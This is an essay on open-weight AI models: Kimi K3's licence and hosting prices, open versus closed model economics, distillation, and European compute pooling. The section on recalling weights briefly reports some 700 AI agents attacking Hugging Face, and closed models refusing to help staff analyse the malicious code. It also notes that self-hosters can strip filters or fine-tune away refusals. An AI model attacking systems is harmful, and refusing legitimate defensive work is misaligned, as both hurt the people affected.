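Moonshot first offered K3 only through its own services. Demand exceeded the company's supply of chips, and within days it stopped taking new subscriptions (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). On 27 July it put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would take about 35 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. By 28 July, Fireworks AI, Together AI and several other American hosts were offering the model, according to *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (字母榜, 2026).

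Moonshot repeated these steps with an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It began selling access on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its software, including code that helps many chips work together on one model (The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). NVIDIA, which lists K3 in its model catalogue, notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed the training datasets or how it collected them. Outsiders can therefore run and change K3, but they can't repeat its training or check whether the data included benchmark questions or another company's model outputs.

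### What the licence forbids

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell K3 without paying, with two main conditions:

- A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million of monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

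The $20 million in the first condition refers to a group's total revenue, not just its revenue from K3. A large cloud company with a single K3 customer therefore needs an agreement, while a start-up with $5 million of revenue can host the model for thousands of customers without one. Neither condition applies to a company that uses K3 only internally. The licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't list banned uses, and it doesn't prohibit training a competing model on K3's answers.

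The hosting condition is new. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only the display rule to a standard open-source licence. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will take a share of the hosts' revenue. For a large host, K3 is closer to a club good than a public good, because Moonshot can use the law to keep the host from selling it, even though the file is still easy to copy.

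### What the hosts charge

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to the model and host they choose. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page lists 28 offers of K3 from 19 hosts. The list prices run from $0.15 to $4.50 per million input tokens and from $9.50 to $22.50 per million output tokens. Customers often pay less than the list price for input, because hosts give a discount on text they have recently processed and stored. These are the average prices that customers actually paid for some of the offers:

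| Offer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Share of K3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | $0.14 | $9.60 | 14.4% |
| Second | $0.63 | $15.00 | 11.4% |
| Third | $0.15 | $16.00 | 9.8% |
| Fourth | $0.52 | $15.00 | 8.1% |

The cheapest host doesn't get all the customers, partly because hosts also differ in speed and reliability. A job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost about $2.40 with the most used offer and $7.80 with the second most used.

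Ten of the 28 offers list Moonshot's own price of $3 for input and $15 for output. Hosts may have copied that price, or their agreements with Moonshot may make it hard to charge less.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* puts the cost of serving the model on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at $0.12 per million tokens when each chip produces 3,976 tokens a second. That implies a chip cost of about $1.72 an hour. At $4.08 an hour, April's short-term rental price for Blackwell chips, the cost would be $0.29 per million. Both per-token figures appear to count input and output together. If 99 of every 100 tokens are input, the most-used offer charges an average of about $0.24 per million. A host that owns cheap chips could make money at that price, but one that rents them at $4.08 an hour would lose money. Competition seems to have left little room for profit on the cheapest offers.

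Customers can also fine-tune K3, which means training it further on their own examples. Adjusting all 2.8 trillion parameters would need a large cluster, so many developers use a cheaper method called LoRA. It leaves each large grid of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, it contains 49 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 224,000, less than 0.5% as many. A host can keep one copy of K3 and add each customer's B and A when that customer sends a request.

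### Why customers paid more for closed models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, even though open models cost 84% less on average, weighted by use. In another of their comparisons, open models cost $0.23 per million tokens and closed models cost $1.86, a difference of 87%. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

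They attribute the price gap mainly to competition. Sixteen hosts sold access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue needed prices, usage and test scores for the same models to find out what customers could have saved. The spelling of a model's name often differed between OpenRouter and the two testing sites they used. They matched the difficult cases by hand and the rest automatically, using identical or similar names, and then reviewed those automatic matches.

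For each closed model in each week from June to August, the study looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. Qwen3 235B, for instance, scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. If there was such a model, the study assumed that every customer of the closed model switched to it. It repeated this for four benchmarks and used three rules to choose when several open models qualified.

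| Open model chosen | Share of spending saved | Saving across the market in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 57.4% | $20.1 billion |
| Best value | 70.6% | $24.8 billion |
| Lowest price | 80.0% | $28.1 billion |

The last column assumes that the whole market behaved like OpenRouter and was worth $35.1 billion, an estimate based on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. With larger estimates of the market, the saving could reach $48.3 billion.

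Nagle and Yue also estimated that customers who used open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more without them, because many could have switched to a cheap closed model.

### Does a better score mean a better model?

The $24.8 billion estimate assumes that an open model with a higher benchmark score would do a customer's work at least as well. But which model scores higher can depend on the benchmark. In recent results, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, K3.1 Pro scores 39.4% and Astra 65.8%. Under Nagle and Yue's method, all of Astra's customers would switch to the cheaper K3.1 Pro if the benchmark were Terminal-Bench, and none would if it were HLE-Diamond. Averaging several benchmarks gives a steadier total, but each customer cares about particular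 tasks.

Results in everyday use can differ from test scores too. The Agent Arena ranking is based on more than 17,500 real sessions, using evidence such as whether users confirmed that a job was finished or complained about the result. K3.1 Pro came first among open models but only 13th overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored less than a point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

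The price per token can also mislead. If an open model costs 84% less per token but needs three times as many tokens to finish a job, the customer saves only 52%.

Mistakes may matter more than either. Suppose a job costs $1 on a closed model and $0.16 on an open one, and each failure wastes $10 of an employee's time. The $0.84 saving disappears if the open model fails 8.4 percentage points more often. A company that sorts customer emails, where a mistake costs a few cents, should probably choose the open model even if it fails more often.

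Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may have had good reasons for their choices, because benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability, companies have to rewrite their instructions when they change models, and a large developer gives them someone to hold responsible if things go wrong. Some organisations the researchers spoke to were also misinformed. Some believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, and others worried that foreign agents might intercept their questions to a foreign model, even if it ran on local machines.

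The estimate also holds prices constant. If most customers switched at once during a chip shortage, hosts would raise their prices and chip owners would keep part of the saving. Closed developers would lose revenue that helps pay for their next models. The $24.8 billion is therefore better evidence of how much customers will pay for qualities that benchmarks don't measure than of how much they wasted.

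### From 20% to 69% of tokens

In a snapshot of OpenRouter from around mid-2026, Tunguz found that open models produced 69.1% of the tokens. This is higher than Nagle and Yue's 20% because open models improved a great deal in the intervening year. Chinese models, most of them open, produced 1.2% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in December 2024. By July 2026 the figure was 58%, according to The Business Times' *随着美国在人工智能领域加大赌注，中国能否凭借开放权重模型赢得世界？*.

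A share of tokens is also very different from a share of revenue. If open models still cost 16% as much as closed ones, their share of the money would be

(0.691 × 0.16) ÷ (0.691 × 0.16 + 0.309) ≈ 26%.

Closed models would still earn about three-quarters of the revenue. Low prices also encourage developers to give open models the jobs that use the most tokens.

Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Its figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and everyone who runs a model on their own chips. Its users are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch. If open models produced 15% of tokens everywhere else, adding OpenRouter's 69% would raise their share of the whole market to only about 15.5%. Tunguz also notes that open models still account for a fraction of all inference.

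### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in scores was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025.

Nagle and Yue had found open models catching up faster. On GPQA, these models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, but only 13 weeks a year later. The two measures differ, but together they suggest that the gap narrowed quickly and then stopped narrowing.

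The gap may have started to narrow again in the autumn. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November that it had shrunk after Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral released those of Large 4. K3.1 Pro's scores support this for some tasks, but its 13th place in Agent Arena suggests that closed models still have an advantage in daily work.

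A four-month delay hardly matters to many customers. A company that was happy with a closed model in the spring could often get similar results from an open one by the autumn, for much less money.

### Who pays for training

Moonshot sells subscriptions and charges for requests to its own servers, but its period as the only seller of K3 lasted just eleven days. If a closed model earned $500 million a year above its running costs, at a steady rate, it would earn about $15 million of that in eleven days.

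Payments from hosts could bring in more, but they have the same pricing problem as closed models. In the example with three customer groups, a royalty of $2 per million tokens would cover the $500 million training cost but price out the students and researchers.

Other companies release weights to sell complements, products that people buy more of when the model is cheap. Alibaba rents out cloud servers, and Nvidia, which also publishes open models, sells chips. Neither needs to profit from a model that brings in enough customers for its other products. In 2024, Meta gave a similar reason for releasing its Llama models, saying that selling access to models wasn't its business.

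Open release also brought Moonshot attention. Its first Kimi model was closed and drew little interest, according to Interconnected, and the company began publishing weights for later versions. By July 2026 it was on the front page of the New York Times and preparing to go public. Publishing K3's weights also let other companies serve the model to customers on their chips when Moonshot was short of its own.

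The Chinese government supports open models politically. President Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time in July, and China promised to offer AI as an "international public good". This support may help companies find investors and cheap computing, but it doesn't show that the state paid for K3.

A company can also use open models to attract customers and then keep its best model closed. Alibaba has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. Moonshot's new hosting condition is a smaller step in that direction.

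### A model of openness as an investment

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure how much of the reward for openness comes later. They used data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, based on its weights, licence, data, design and how easily others could fine-tune and run it. To measure demand, they counted how many new models developers built on it each month.

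In their theory, a company chooses how open to make its model and developers then choose which model to build on. Greater openness helps competitors, which is a cost. But it also attracts developers, whose fine-tuning methods, bug reports and applications help the company to improve its next model. In simplified form:

next model's quality = 0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × number of developers + effect of size + chance

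An extra 100 developers would add 0.05 to the next model's quality, on a scale where the best model in the data scored 0.575. A company keeps increasing openness until the extra cost equals the extra income now plus the value of a better model later. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term gains cover less than half of the cost, so companies would have to expect substantial later gains to make their choices worthwhile. Only Qwen had a short-term gain clearly above zero.

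In the model, there is also a reason to close the best AI models. Openness attracted more developers to weaker AI models, but this benefit shrank as quality rose and reached zero at a quality score of about 0.43. This could be because few developers can run a very large AI model themselves.

The evidence for the later gains is fairly weak. To estimate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu assumed that each developer was worth 2.5 units to the company in the short term, but they then estimated the same quantity at only 0.03. They repeated the calculation to make the two figures agree, but the results were unstable. The theory also allows for only two kinds of gain, so the estimated later gains could partly reflect state support, a founder's principles or overoptimism. The estimate of developers' effect on quality is based on just 62 pairs of models. The broad finding that openness loses money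 at first is more convincing than the exact split.

### Grants, prizes and buyouts

Governments could pay for open models directly, so that developers wouldn't have to recover the cost from users. They could do so in three ways.

| Method | When the developer gets the money | Who bears the loss if training fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before training | Taxpayers | Choosing a capable team |
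| Prize | After the model passes a test | Developer | Writing a test that is hard to game |
| Buyout | After companies have bid for the model | Developer | Getting realistic bids quickly |

Grants suit universities and small companies that can't raise the money themselves, and governments can use grants to commission a model together. A prize costs taxpayers nothing if everyone fails, but several companies may each spend $500 million on chips to compete for it, and only one gets paid.

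The economist Michael Kremer proposed the third method for inventions in *Patent Buyouts* (1998). A government estimates a patent's commercial value by inviting companies to bid for it. It then usually pays the inventor that amount plus a bonus and lets everyone use the invention. In a few randomly chosen cases, the highest bidder has to buy the patent instead, which gives companies a reason to bid seriously.

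In the three-group example, a company that bought the model and kept it closed could earn $900 million above running costs, so bids might approach that amount. If the government paid $900 million and published the weights, competition would push the price towards $1. The benefit to users above running costs would then be $1.5 billion, with $900 million going to large companies, $450 million to small ones and $150 million to students and researchers. Taxpayers would still pay $400 million more than the training cost, before any bonus.

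Buyouts would be harder for AI models than for patents. A new drug can stay valuable for decades, but an AI model may have a cheaper open competitor within months. Bidders would need time to test the model without getting a copy of the weights. The government would also have to finish its safety tests before the purchase, because it couldn't undo the release.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000 at $40 per million tokens, Anthropic's starting price for output from Claude Mythos 5.2. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, though the developer still needs a capable model to start from.

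Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast. Anthropic had earlier complained publicly about roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Because of the June ban, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That could have been long enough for Fable to help with the last stages of training, but K3 must have learned most of its general knowledge earlier. Moonshot might also have used older Claude models. There doesn't seem to be public evidence of how much distillation contributed to K3, and outsiders can't check because Moonshot hasn't disclosed its data.

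Closed developers argue that distillation lets competitors benefit from research they didn't pay for. If a follower can copy most of a model's abilities within weeks, investors have less reason to fund the next one, which is the problem Romer described. But customers gain from cheaper models, and AI companies themselves trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. A ban on distillation would also be hard to enforce, since a distiller's questions can look much like an ordinary business customer's.

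Fraudulent accounts are a clearer wrong than distillation, and Anthropic can sue over them or close them without any restriction on open weights. But the two issues have become mixed up in Washington. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter urging the government not to restrict open models too early. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed it over the following weekend, while OpenAI continued to warn officials about distillation.

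Anthropic hadn't signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a general ban and that ordinary open models were valuable to the public. He wanted action against industrial distillation, limits on chip exports to China, and safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to hosts of open models, and Anthropic competes with those hosts.

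### Nobody can recall the weights

Moonshot can filter requests on its own servers, but people who run K3 themselves can leave out the filter. They can also fine-tune the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

One partial solution is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. The published model solves 81% of the problems in Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. The reduction is modest, and a skilled attacker could try to reverse it by training the model on hacking examples. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models score higher than K3.1 Pro on other hacking tests, so attackers who can get around those companies' safeguards may still prefer the closed models.

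Open weights also help defenders. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards stopped them from examining the malicious code. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on their own servers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and contain the intrusion, according to 字母榜.

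Holding the weights also protects people from sudden bans like the one on Fable in June. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. The developer of a closed model may have changed or retired it by then.

The American government has some power over hosts, and Moonshot's new licence may have increased it. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government forbid people to use freely downloaded weights, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. The government could more easily forbid contracts with Moonshot. If it did, large American hosts would have to stop selling K3, but companies could still run their own copies internally.

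Open release is easiest to justify for models that add little to what attackers can already do but substantially benefit defenders and researchers. The case for waiting is stronger for a model with new and dangerous abilities, because its developer cannot take back the weights once they are published. Moonshot already sells access to each model on its own servers for about twelve days before it publishes the weights. A developer could extend that period to several months for its most capable models, and use the time to look for misuse and let others fix their software. The White House's reported exemption for American open-weight models makes little sense on these grounds.

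### What a free download leaves out

K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 H100s, and processing requests would take more. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a user would need at least three servers. The typical American academic with four GPUs couldn't load the model. At March's price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, 24 H100s would cost about $41,000 a month. The same money would buy around 170 billion tokens at $0.24 per million.

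Most people will therefore use K3 through a host and lose some of the benefits of openness. The host can raise its prices, close their accounts or read their data, much as a closed developer could. Users can at least move to another host without changing models.

Smaller open models are much easier to run, and some work on a laptop. But users also need technical skills, and often data in their own language. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, examines what AI would need to qualify as a "digital public good", a label that an international alliance gives to open technology that serves development. The university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, notes in a foreword that no AI system has yet received the label.

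Public compute could fill part of the gap. Running K3 on 24 H100s for a month takes about 17,500 GPU-hours, well within the 50,000 that a European start-up can request through EuroHPC's fast lane. The start-up could test or fine-tune K3 with that allocation, but the rules bar production use, so it would need another host to serve customers.

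## Countries pooling compute to build a shared model

Few countries have enough chips to train a frontier model, but several could combine theirs, train one model and each keep a copy. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, examines how Europe could do this with distributed training, which lets data centres in different places work on the same model. The EU has commissioned an open model of at least 400 billion parameters, which an Italian-led consortium is preparing to train on a single supercomputer.

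### Europe's three bottlenecks

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think a lack of capital is the main reason Europe lags in AI, but they focus on three other bottlenecks: power, chips and politics.

Until recently, a frontier training run needed all its chips in one place, along with a huge supply of electricity. Euronews (2026) reports that new data centres in Europe's main markets wait 7 to 10 years on average for a grid connection. The Netherlands and Frankfurt have effectively banned new connections until at least 2030. Splitting a run across smaller sites could let countries join several grid queues at once, and utilities are more willing to supply smaller sites than one that needs several gigawatts.

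The political bottleneck arises because governments each want a data centre at home. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* attributes this to the lack of any way to share the gains if one country hosts everything. Distributed training could let more countries host part of the project and make it easier for countries outside the EU to join.

Distributed training can't relieve the shortage of chips. RAND estimates Europe's working capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. By 2030 it expects about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States, if companies and governments build every project that is confirmed or likely.

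The figures for 2026 may be too low. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the two organisations must be counting differently. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, say the EU has 5% of the world's AI compute. That would be 600,000–800,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 12–16 million in use worldwide.

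Even RAND's lower figure would allow a large training run. If all 123,000 H100-equivalents ran for 90 days at 40% of their top training speed, they would perform about

123,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁶ calculations.

This much compute is enough to train a model of about 1.8 trillion parameters, using the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. JUPITER, Europe's largest public AI machine, has about a fifth as many chips and could train a model a little under half that size in the same time.

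However, this calculation assumes that every chip owner in Europe stops all other work for three months and that linking the sites wastes no compute. Even a tenth of the chips would be a lot to ask for, but it could train a model of about 560 billion parameters.

Past experience also suggests that owners may not be eager to share. EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, already links GPUs at seven sites. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026) reports that few well-defined projects really need computing from several countries, and that EGI has no sustainable business model for cross-border use. A shared frontier model would be such a project, but someone would still have to pay the sites.

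### How separate sites train one model

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process some text and then combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step, often several times a minute. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of changes is about 288 gigabytes. The cables inside a data centre can carry that much data quickly, but ordinary internet connections can't.

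Distributed training reduces the number of exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and receives different text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps.
3. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is its update.
4. It compresses the update, usually by sending only the largest changes and rounding them. It saves the remainder and adds it to the next update, a method that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* calls error feedback.
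5. The sites average their updates, apply the result to the shared model and start again from there.

Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, give more weight to sites that have processed more text. For two sites, the main part of their rule is

new weight = old weight + 0.7 × (p₁ × change₁ + p₂ × change₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the sites' shares of the tokens. Suppose the first site processed three-quarters of the tokens and raised a weight by 0.06, while the second raised it by 0.02. The weighted average is 0.05, so the shared weight rises by 0.035. The full method also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds.

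Participants can greatly reduce the data they exchange during training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a model trained over the internet by participants who exchanged updates once every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Combined with the less frequent exchanges, it cut traffic by a factor of almost 4,400.

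Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the download limit as 500 megabits per second, but they may have meant megabytes. Each participant had to fetch up to 19 updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, far longer than the 70 seconds reported. National supercomputing centres usually have faster connections than either figure.

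### What it costs in speed and quality

In an experiment closer to the European case, Palanciyan and colleagues trained one small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. In a separate test on LUMI, they measured how much time exchanging weights and saving progress took.

| Steps between exchanges | Time per round | Share spent on exchanging and saving |
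|---|---|---|
| 100 | 348 seconds | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,881 seconds | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 3,718 seconds | 3.1% |

Less frequent exchanges save time, but the copies drift further apart between merges, which can make the model worse. The three-site model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained on Snellius alone. A version trained on Snellius with a better learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, reached 24.5.

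Pooling was slower too. LUMI and Snellius together took 19 hours and 48 minutes to do the training that Snellius did alone in under six hours. The sites exchanged weights every 100 steps in that run, and a fast machine can spend most of the time between exchanges waiting for a slow one. Palanciyan and colleagues reduced the waiting by giving the faster machine more text per step. They conclude that such training is "operational rather than competitive" today, meaning it lets researchers combine small allocations they couldn't otherwise use for one model.

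The system coped well with interruptions. Public supercomputers run jobs in queues and stop them at a time limit, so sites constantly join and leave. A coordinator assigned each site blocks of training text and reclaimed them if the site stopped responding. Sites dropped out four times during the three-site run, but the system didn't lose any text or train on any of it twice.

Training split between distant sites works much better when one company controls fast links at both ends. NVIDIA split training of a 340-billion-parameter model across about 3,000 GPUs in data centres 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96% of the speed of a single site. European governments could probably get closer to this than to Palanciyan and colleagues' result if they built similar machines and reserved good connections between them. RAND recommends that the EU start by surveying its cross-border fibre and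 spare grid capacity.

### The largest runs so far

Which multi-site training run counts as the largest depends on whether one owner or many supplied the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one company trained across several sites. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained by many contributors at many sites, which is closer to what countries pooling compute would do.

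Covenant-72B seems to be the largest training run on chips from many owners to produce a finished model with published weights and a detailed account of its training. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with up to 20 in any one round. Anyone with enough chips could join, so software tested whether each participant's updates improved the model before accepting them. Governments that don't fully trust one another could use the same kind of check.

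Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It scored lower than Llama 2 on some other tests. The comparison shows that distributed training can produce a respectable model, though one well behind today's frontier, since Llama 2 came out in 2023.

Other developers claim larger runs. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but in March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights when it finishes. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announced a 100-billion-parameter run in June. Macrocosmos also points out that Covenant's method requires every participant to hold the whole model, so the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Each of Covenant's participants needed eight Nvidia B200 chips, at about $50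 an hour.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. The hypothetical run on all of Europe's chips would be roughly 800 times as large, so RAND's case depends on whether methods that work among many owners still work at that scale.

### The model the EU has commissioned

In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build an open model of at least 400 billion parameters. The entry rules, listed in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, required a private company under EU control to lead each bid and applicants to have experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. The winner must publish the weights and architecture.

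In June, the European Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its other members are two German research institutes, Fraunhofer IAIS and Fraunhofer IIS. The model must cover all 24 official EU languages.

EuroHPC JU offered the winner up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for a year. On JUPITER alone, that share would be about 600 H100-equivalents, or 5.3 million GPU-hours over the year. That would cost about $12 million at March's rental price of $2.35 per GPU-hour. The award could be a few times larger, since EuroHPC JU has other machines.

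By November the consortium had tested a design with 952 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 33 billion. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that engineers raised its speed on 384 of JUPITER's GPUs from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 600 GPUs could process about 25 trillion tokens in a year, which is a reasonable amount of text for a model this size. These were speed tests, and EUROPA doesn't appear to have released a trained model yet.

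EUROPA's tests show how much engineering a shared scientific machine needs, because JUPITER's connections between servers are slow compared with the connections inside each server. European countries paid for JUPITER together, but the tests took place inside one building, so they don't show whether RAND's plan to link sites would work.

Domyn may also use its own chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* that Domyn raised about $1.1 billion in August to expand its supercomputer in southern Italy. About 90% of that was debt, so Domyn will need paying customers even if it gives this model away.

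### Who would vote and who would own the weights

Abecassis and colleagues propose a more ambitious partnership of "bridge powers", their term for countries other than the United States and China that have useful AI resources. Members would pool computing, researchers and specialised data. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the same proposal in a shorter form. It adds detail but isn't independent support.

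The article suggests that countries share the training and each run the finished model on their own chips. This division makes sense because members pay for training only once, while inference costs depend on use. The article also suggests having a few core sites, with members contributing money or resources in kind.

| | EU competition | Oxford blueprint and OECD.AI article |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | The EU and national governments provide compute, and the consortium builds the model | Member countries provide money, chips, researchers and data |
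| Who decides | Public bodies choose the winner, which then designs the model within the rules | A joint organisation with "agile governance", but the article gives no voting rule |
| Who controls the weights | The consortium, until it publishes them | Left open, though licences would share the benefits |
| Whether outsiders can use the model | Yes | Depends on the licences |

Both texts cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The article adds ITER, an international fusion project. The three work differently. At CERN, richer countries pay more, but each member has one vote. ITER's members contribute mostly reactor parts, and all of them can use the resulting technology. Airbus began as a partnership of national manufacturers and became an ordinary company with shareholders.

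The voting rule would matter when members disagreed about, say, which languages to favour. Suppose five countries pay 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the cost. With one vote each, the three smallest payers could outvote the two that provide 65% of the money. If votes matched payments, those two could decide every vote. A better rule might require a majority of countries that together pay more than half the cost. The EU uses a similar double majority for most laws, but counts population instead of money.

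Ownership is harder to enforce than voting. Covenant and Palanciyan and colleagues used a method in which each site has a complete copy of the weights throughout training. A country that left halfway could keep its copy, and one careless site could leak the shared model. Members could split the model so that no site holds all of it, but the sites would then have to exchange data far more often. Complete copies also have an advantage, because a country that switched off its site couldn't stop the others from continuing.

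### The free-rider problem

Suppose a model costs €5 billion to train and is worth €2 billion to each of five countries. If each pays €1 billion, each gains a net €1 billion. But if they plan to publish the weights, a country that pays nothing gets the full €2 billion, provided the others still build the model.

| Countries that pay | Cost to each | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each non-payer |
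|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €1 billion | €1 billion | – |
| 4 | €1.25 billion | €0.75 billion | €2 billion |
| 3 | €1.67 billion | €0.33 billion | €2 billion |
| 2 | €2.5 billion | −€0.5 billion | €2 billion, if they built it |

Two countries building the model alone would lose money, so at least three of the five have to pay. If only three remain, none of them can gain by leaving, because the project would collapse. The model might still get built, with two countries getting it for free. But every country would like to be one of those two, so all five may wait for the others to commit.

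The countries could agree that nobody pays unless all five sign. A country that refused would then get nothing. But its government might doubt that the other four would keep to the agreement, since they would still gain €0.75 billion each by going ahead without it.

Limiting access to countries that pay removes the temptation to let others fund the model, so each of the five does better by contributing €1 billion. But if 20 poorer countries would each gain €0.5 billion from the model, excluding them wastes €10 billion of benefit, as much as the members receive, even though giving them copies would cost almost nothing.

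The members could sell licences instead. At €0.4 billion each, all 20 countries would buy one, raising €8 billion, more than the training cost. But a rich country could then buy a licence for less than half a member's share instead of joining. To prevent this, the partnership would have to charge rich outsiders more than €1 billion and poor ones €0.4 billion, much like the individualised prices in Buchanan's clubs.

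Another option is to give members the model first and publish it later. In the example, a country does better by paying if more than half of its €2 billion benefit comes during the members-only period. That may be hard, because open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, so a competing free model could come out before the period ended.

The EU's common budget partly solves the problem of free-riding, since a member state can't withhold its share in the hope of getting the model for free. Contributors can also influence what the model does well, so a country that wants it to work well in Estonian or Maltese has a reason to help pay for it. Australia can download EUROPA's model for free but has no such influence.

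### Slow decisions and a moving target

International projects can take decades to agree on. Governments began discussing ITER in 1985 and signed the agreement to build it in 2006. AI developers move much faster. OpenAI's computing power, measured in electricity, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If countries negotiated a partnership for two years, a competitor growing at that rate would end the period with about nine times the computing power it had when talks began.

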